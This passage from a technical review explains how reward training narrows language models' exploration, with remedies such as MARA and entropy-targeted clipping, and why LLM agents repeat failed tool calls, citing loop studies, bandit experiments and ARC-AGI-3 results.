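*Ring-Zero* (2026) tested this on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. According to the paper, training first brings out unused abilities and then makes the model more reliable within its new limits. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view, arguing that without exploration from outside, training mainly changes the probabilities of solutions the base model already produces.

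This disagreement depends partly on the choice of k. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and training raises this to one in ten. With k = 256 tries, the base model would almost certainly fail and the trained model would almost certainly succeed, which looks like a new ability. With k = 100,000, the base model would almost certainly succeed too, so the same change looks like better reliability. Yue and colleagues recognise that random text would eventually contain any solution, and defend their choice of k as a practical number of tries. By that standard, training can extend a model's abilities on some problems while reducing them on a larger number.

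### When the best solution is itself narrow

Narrowing might seem to be a failure of the search, which better exploration would fix. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective can ask for a narrow result even if training works perfectly. The objective they study is

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the trained model's policy and π_ref is the policy of a reference model, usually the model before reward training. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. Developers often include this penalty to keep a model's writing coherent.

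The case of two correct answers shows the problem. Let the trained model give them probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the reference model r₁ and r₂. Hold the total p₁ + p₂ fixed. Both answers have the same reward, so dividing the total differently between them has no effect on the average reward. The best division is therefore the one with the smallest penalty, which depends on

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂).

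Moving a little probability from the second answer to the first changes this sum at a rate of ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂). At the minimum the rate is zero, so

p₁/p₂ = r₁/r₂.

The best policy keeps the reference model's odds between correct answers, whatever the value of β. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the best policy is too.

When two answers earn different rewards, training multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by e^(difference in reward / β). With β at 0.001, a common setting, a difference of 0.1 multiplies those odds by more than 10^43, so in practice the model gives only one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that an entropy bonus has the same weakness.

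*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the argument by training a model with three billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Under the theory, it should have kept its original odds. If it sometimes wrote 2 before training, the complete collapse suggests that crowding out during training added to the bias in the objective.

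Their remedy, called MARA, gives correct answers extra reward for being unlikely under the reference model. Each correct answer y gets the reward of the likeliest correct answer in the batch, z, plus

β × [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 15% and 1%, and β is 0.1. The rarer answer gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, which is just enough to cancel the original 15-to-1 odds against it.

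| Answer | Reference model | Best policy, ordinary reward | Best policy, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier correct answer | 15% | 93.7% | 50% |
| Rarer correct answer | 1% | 6.2% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 84% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

In many runs with MARA, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. On a set of creative questions, the best version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of response, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and also scored higher on quality. But one of the three diversity measures did not improve over the base model, and gains in a drug-design task were modest.

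*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a similar cause and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. The best policy then chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two equally good outcomes are equally likely. An outcome with half the reward of another is still chosen half as often, which is useful for finding new molecules but less useful for answering an exam question.

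These arguments explain why a model settles on one of several correct answers, but not why it loses the ability to solve some problems. In the table, even the rarer correct answer becomes more likely under the ordinary reward. The same is true of every correct answer to a problem the reference model sometimes gets wrong, so perfect training would raise pass@k on such problems. The losses at large k must come from something else, such as limited sampling or the effect that training on one problem has on others. Consistent with this, adding a small KL penalty in Yue and colleagues' experiments left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

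### Changing the update

Other remedies keep the same reward but limit how quickly a model becomes certain. GRPO normally ignores any further benefit from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round of updates. *DAPO* points out that this limit has little effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, which can't rise by more than about 11% anyway, but stops a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above about 0.012. Its "clip-higher" method raises the limit to 28%. If a token rose by the maximum each time, it would then go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22.

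Clip-higher kept entropy up and produced more varied solutions, but it had a smaller effect on accuracy. *DAPO* added several changes to GRPO one at a time and measured the score after each on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, while discarding groups of samples that provided no training signal raised it from 42% to 50%. The order of the changes may have affected these gains, but most of the improvement from 30% to 50% came from making better use of the samples the model already produced.

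An entropy bonus, which had been essential for the game-playing agent A3C, was less useful for language models. Cui and colleagues found that small weights hardly affected entropy, while a weight of 0.01 made it rise uncontrollably. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform other methods. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also kept entropy stable, but made the trained model perform worse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse in entropy.

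A model can also have high entropy without trying much that is useful. *DAPO* describes a form of training in which entropy rose unhealthily because the training penalised very long solutions too little, and these often contained gibberish and repeated words.

More selective methods do better. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of tokens, already likely and strongly reinforced, caused most of the fall in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

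| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more good alternatives to preserve. These scores measure how often a single try succeeds, so they show that keeping some variety helped the models learn, but not that the models could solve a wider range of problems. *UloRL* (2025) similarly leaves out tokens in correct solutions that the model already predicts with high confidence. Entropy then rose during training instead of falling.

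*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* explains why one setting for all problems works badly. A model should become more certain on easy problems but needs to keep its answers varied on problems it can only just solve.

### Rewarding variety

A designer can also reward the model for variety directly. In 2025, Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos proposed doing this for language models with count-based exploration bonuses, which are larger for outputs the model has produced less often. Counting is more practical for final answers than for whole solutions, because two solutions almost never match word for word.

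A bonus of this kind could help a model learn even when all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets two wrong answers, 12 on fifteen tries and 35 on the other. With rewards only for correct answers, it would learn nothing from these tries. If each answer also earned a bonus of 0.1/√N, where N is how often that answer has appeared, 35 would earn 0.1 and each 12 about 0.026, so the model would become less likely to answer 12 again.

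A bonus for unusual answers could teach the model to make unusual mistakes, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Making the bonus tiny would not prevent this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group with no correct answers, even a tiny bonus would give the answer 35 an advantage of 3.87, as large as if it had been right. The designer would have to limit the bonus in some other way.

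*SAGE* (2026) rewards unusual reasoning less directly. It keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference policy, giving more weight to reasoning that is surprising or uncertain by the model's own probabilities. Since the best policy keeps the reference's odds between equally good answers, changing the reference changes which of those answers stay likely. The paper reports consistent improvements in pass@1 and pass@k on three sets of mathematics problems. This is some evidence for a curiosity-like drive in language models, though the reward for correct answers still determines which unusual solutions are reinforced.

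Training can also reward a group of attempts if at least one succeeds. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, a second solves only the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem.

| How often the model uses the first method | Solved in one try | Solved in two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 60% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 76% |

A model trained to succeed in one try should always use the first method, even if it explored both thoroughly during training, while one trained to succeed within two tries should mix them. The two-try goal encourages variety without any reward for novelty. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' agents learned to explore when a later attempt could benefit.

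*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) objects that rewarding groups gives designers little control over what the model explores, as do entropy bonuses and changed clipping limits. In the example, the model already has two methods and only has to use both. If it has no method that works, rewarding the group doesn't supply one.

### Bringing in solutions from outside

A model can get past that limit by learning from solutions it didn't write. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries tested, including the large numbers at which reward-trained models fell behind their base models.

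With outside help, reward training can also work on problems from which a model would otherwise learn nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and gives the model small hints from a teacher. Once some of the model's tries at a problem succeed, the tries earn unequal rewards, and ordinary training can reinforce what worked. The paper reports that this extends the range of problems the model can solve. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* warns that such help can be expensive and hard to scale, particularly when it consists of complete correct solutions.

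A weaker model can help a stronger one explore. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), smaller and weaker models write the beginnings of solutions, and the model being trained continues from them. This did better than ordinary reward training in most tests. The weaker models probably added little mathematical knowledge, but they started problems in ways the stronger model rarely tried.

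## Why language-model agents repeat failed actions

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command, and the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The model then writes its next action. Such agents often repeat a failed action exactly, even after receiving an error message.

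Experiments have found several reasons why language-model agents repeat failed actions, and most of them concern how the model uses the record of what it has already done. These causes are different from a missing urge to explore, although that would produce similar behaviour.

### How often agents loop

Researchers define loops differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models play a game where they had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following at most 30 links. They counted a game as containing a loop if the model visited any page more than once.

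Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy games, where the shortest route was three or four links, and still won 62% of the games in which it looped. It looped in 86% of the hard games, where the shortest route was seven or eight links, and won only 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't loop. In the medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time. Kimi K2 won 29% of the games in which it looped, and Llama won 17%.

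This definition also covers a player who sensibly backs out of a dead end, but many of the loops were less reasonable. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village. It spent most of the last 23 steps going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two nearby places, because each looked like the best next step from the other. It did this even though the prompt listed every page it had visited. In nearly all the loops that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, the model's written reasoning mentioned the repetition, but the model often didn't change its strategy.

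Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *DeLoop*, where a run loops if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, so the repeat gives no new information. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that take many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 34.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44.0%.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested a model with half a billion parameters on 24 simulated office tasks, such as finding a contact or setting a reminder. Of the model's failed actions, 31% were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run.

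Runs with loops fail more often. With a summarised history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the CodeGym runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. This doesn't show how many of the failures the loops caused, because hard tasks can lead to both loops and failure, and longer runs have more chances to contain a repeat.

### Copying from the context

Gumaan found that recording a failed call made six language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely on average to repeat it. He measured how likely each model was to write a particular faulty call, first before any attempt and then after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. The faulty call's average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

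The record adds both the text of the call and the fact that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. This version still produced 83% of the increase, so most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect, but quoting the call in it made repetition slightly more likely. Having the same call fail twice multiplied its probability by a further factor of about 28 on a typical item.

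A clearer error message can't do much about these copying loops, but changing the context might. Gumaan tried several changes with the half-billion-parameter model, which always output the most likely next token.

| How the harness handled a failed call | Failed actions that copied an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
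| Did the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deleted the call and its error message | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The instruction didn't clearly reduce repetition, since a drop of this size could easily be chance with 24 tasks. The model solved more tasks with the instruction, but the experiment doesn't show why.

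Deleting the failure was by far the worst option. It restored the exact context that had produced the faulty call, so a model that always generates the most likely text will generate the same call again. Preventing this requires some change to the context other than the addition of the failed call.

Blocking repeated actions nearly eliminated them but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The agent still needed a better action to try, and this small model often didn't produce one. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call.

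### Losing the record

Long tasks can produce more history than fits in a model's context, so harnesses often replace the older part with a summary. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B summarise its history whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the share of CodeGym runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the share was 64.7%.

One experiment tested whether agents repeat calls because the records of those calls are missing. It used two versions of 300 partly summarised histories. One version kept the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and the other omitted both. The experiment sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

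This is strong evidence that lost history causes repetition, because the two versions differed only in their record of past actions. An agent with no record of searching a place may have good reason to search it. A stronger drive to explore could even make the agent return, because the place would look new.

Lost history can't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history available. With summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context in about a quarter of runs. Even when the summaries were designed to list the agent's past actions, it looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

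A record of a call made repetition more likely in Gumaan's measurements and less likely in those of Chen and colleagues. One probable reason is that Gumaan wrote the faulty calls himself, and the models had been unlikely to make them, whereas the calls in the other study were the agent's own choices. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it chose the repeated call 73.7% of the time when given only the history from before it first made that call, and 16.5% of the time when given the full history, which included the record of that call. A record can therefore introduce a bad call that the model was unlikely to make, but it can also show that a job is done. The studies also differed in model size and in whether the recorded calls had failed.

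### Avoiding a harder step

A model can also loop because going back is easier to learn than going forward. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied this in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, where the loops occur in the reasoning text rather than in tool calls. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same passage of 30 words or word-pieces at least 20 times.

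A 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition when it always chose the most likely next token. The larger model that had written its training examples looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning, because if the smaller model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more often.

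Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of *n* possible steps is right. The student fits the training examples best by dividing the 70% equally among those steps, which gives each a probability of 0.7/*n*. Going back is the same action in every problem, so it keeps its full 30%.

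| Steps the student can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | The right step |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | One of the two steps |
| 3 | 23% | 30% | Going back |
| 5 | 14% | 30% | Going back |

With three or more such steps, a student that always takes the most likely action goes back every time, even though its teacher went forward more than twice as often as back.

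Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small model on mazes. In each maze, a path led from the start to a junction with five corridors, only one of which led to the goal. In the training examples, the agent moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. When the trained model always took the most likely action, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, though picking one corridor at random would have succeeded in 20%. Shorter corridors made the right choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

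The model in the maze gave most of its probability to going forward, but divided it among so many corridors that no single one was more likely than going back. This behaviour has been called risk aversion, and it might look like a reluctance to explore, but the model received no reward for going back and no penalty for choosing a wrong corridor.

The same team found one way such loops can reinforce themselves. They changed one training example in a thousand so that it only went back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained model behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back and forth several times, its probability of doing so again rose towards 1. A few repetitive documents in a language model's training text could plausibly have a similar effect.

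### Always taking the likeliest action

Several of these loops depend on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. A model that decodes greedily isn't necessarily a greedy agent, because the most likely text could describe a careful plan to explore.

In a second maze experiment, Pipis and colleagues removed the difficulty of choosing the right corridor. In the training examples, the agent picked one of the five at random, returned to the start if it was wrong, and picked again. A perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of one in five. The trained model came close, but it gave some corridors a slightly higher probability, and it tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the junction.

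Under greedy decoding, this slight preference led the model to keep making the same choice. It entered its most-visited corridor almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of mazes, compared with about 99% when its choices included some randomness. Copying can't fully explain the repetition, because the model's second choice, which it never took, also tended to stay the same from one visit to the next.

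Changing the training examples worked as well as randomness. When the examples slightly favoured corridors that the walker hadn't yet tried, the trained model never entered the same corridor twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. It had learned by imitation to try new options, without an exploration bonus. This supports the view that varied training can teach exploration, though the task was very simple.

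Randomness is less useful when the model has learned the task badly. In a version of the first maze whose training examples included some wrong corridors, sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the success rate to 72%, but the model's routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 on CodeGym, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop rose from 57.3% to 63.3%.

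Errors in what an agent observes can also interrupt a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, each of which could move only when the others were in the right positions. The agent had to discover these dependencies by trying to move the parts. After each attempt, the simulation had a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what had happened.

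With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a loop, meaning a sequence of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in the trial. When 40% of the reports were false, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high and loops were about 26% less common. Above 40%, success fell and loops became more common again.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that a failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state and has nothing new to prompt a different action. A false report changes what the agent sees. This fits Gumaan's finding that deleting the record of a failed call leads the agent to repeat it. The correlation between loops and failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trial that succeeds early leaves less time for repetition. Zenkri and Brock call the mechanism only plausible and note that the models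 they used are no longer state of the art.

The false reports seem to have worked as crude exploration, much as random actions did for the greedy agent with two levers. They also show that the agent used accurate information poorly, because a good problem-solver should do worse when 40% of what it is told is wrong.

### Training agents on their own recoveries

Chen and colleagues used loops as training data. Whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result, they looked for the first later action in that run that differed from the repeated call and wasn't itself a repeat. They trained the agent to prefer this action to the repeated one, given the history before the repeat. The method, DeLoop, doesn't require information about whether the agent completed the task.

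The table gives results on CodeGym with summarised histories.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

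The two smaller models saved many steps but solved few extra tasks, while the larger ones solved about seven percentage points more of the tasks. As in Gumaan's experiment, breaking loops seems to help most when the model has a better action available.

Part of the reduction came from stopping earlier. The researchers took 250 points at which an agent had looped and asked Qwen3-8B for its next action. Training reduced the share of repeated actions from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share of final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. The agent had mainly learned what to avoid, since the action that had originally ended the loop did not become more common.

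The preferred action in each pair still mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a randomly chosen one, the agent looped in 36% to 42% of runs. Blocking repeated calls was also a poor substitute for training, because the untrained agent kept proposing them in 71.3% of tasks.

The training signal resembles an intrinsic reward because it treats an action as bad when it brings no new information, regardless of its effect on the task. DeLoop is some evidence for the drive view, at least as a way to train agents. But the agent receives no such signal after training. The training also discouraged some useful checks. When repeating a call would have returned something new, the untrained agent repeated it 51.7% of the time and the trained agent 36.1%.

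The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. On web-research questions, the agent trained only on CodeGym looped in 6.4% of runs, down from 22.4%. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a version trained on more varied examples still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%, and solved slightly fewer tasks than before.

### Language models and bandit problems

Agents that use tools can loop for many reasons at once. Bandit problems make it easier to see whether a model explores, because the model's only decision is which lever to pull next.

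In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy, Keegan Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 prompts describing such problems and the results so far. In one test, the best of five levers gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best lever only a few times and then never returned to it, the same kind of lock-in that traps a greedy agent.

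Across all the experiments, only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of how often it had tried each lever and each lever's average reward. When it reasoned step by step but received only the raw list of results, it did not explore reliably, so part of its difficulty was extracting the relevant facts from its history.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by Thomas Schmied and colleagues, examined Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action's reward was low. The largest mostly avoided this but still settled too early on the best action it had found, so copying and greedy choice are separate problems.

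The researchers also asked a model to work out which lever a standard exploration rule would choose. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still pulled the lever that looked best so far in 58% of cases and the one the rule recommended in only 21%. Training on reward made the models explore more, and so did a bonus for untried levers.

In a later paper, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), Harris and Slivkins found that models often struggled to exploit what they had seen, but were useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions. A language model may therefore explore well where its general knowledge helps and poorly among unlabelled levers. Training can improve how a model explores unlabelled levers. Tajwar and colleagues' model became better at finding the best lever after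 practising on other kinds of task.

### Does looping fade with capability?

Larger models loop less in some tests. Pipis and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers under greedy decoding, while one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Gumaan found that larger models copied failed calls less, though they were no better at using the error message. A line through his results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out any one of the six models moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so he warns against treating it as a forecast.

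Size made less difference on CodeGym. With full histories, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 29.0%, 33.3% and 26.0% of runs. Reward training doesn't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues cite a study, RAGEN, in which training over many turns could trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

Task difficulty affects looping at least as much as the choice of model does. Gemini 3 Pro rarely looped in easy Wikipedia games but nearly always did in hard ones. The smallest model in the OpenThinker family looped on 13% of its attempts at easier AIME problems and 51% of its attempts at harder ones. More capable models seem to start looping only on harder tasks, so a test that once produced many loops may stop producing them even though the weakness remains.

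Recent progress in unfamiliar environments has nevertheless been very fast. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. An agent has to experiment to learn what its controls do, how the game responds and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games. An agent that kept repeating its first idea would score close to zero.

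| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7% figure from its Standard harness for comparisons with other models, because that harness is the same for every provider. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

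These results show that language-model agents can investigate a world they don't understand. They can't show whether the agents are curious, because an agent has to find things out to win these games. Only seeking information that had no bearing on the score would be evidence of a curiosity drive.

Astra scored 37 percentage points higher on another harness than on the Standard harness. The model was the same, so a missing drive to explore can't explain its lower score.
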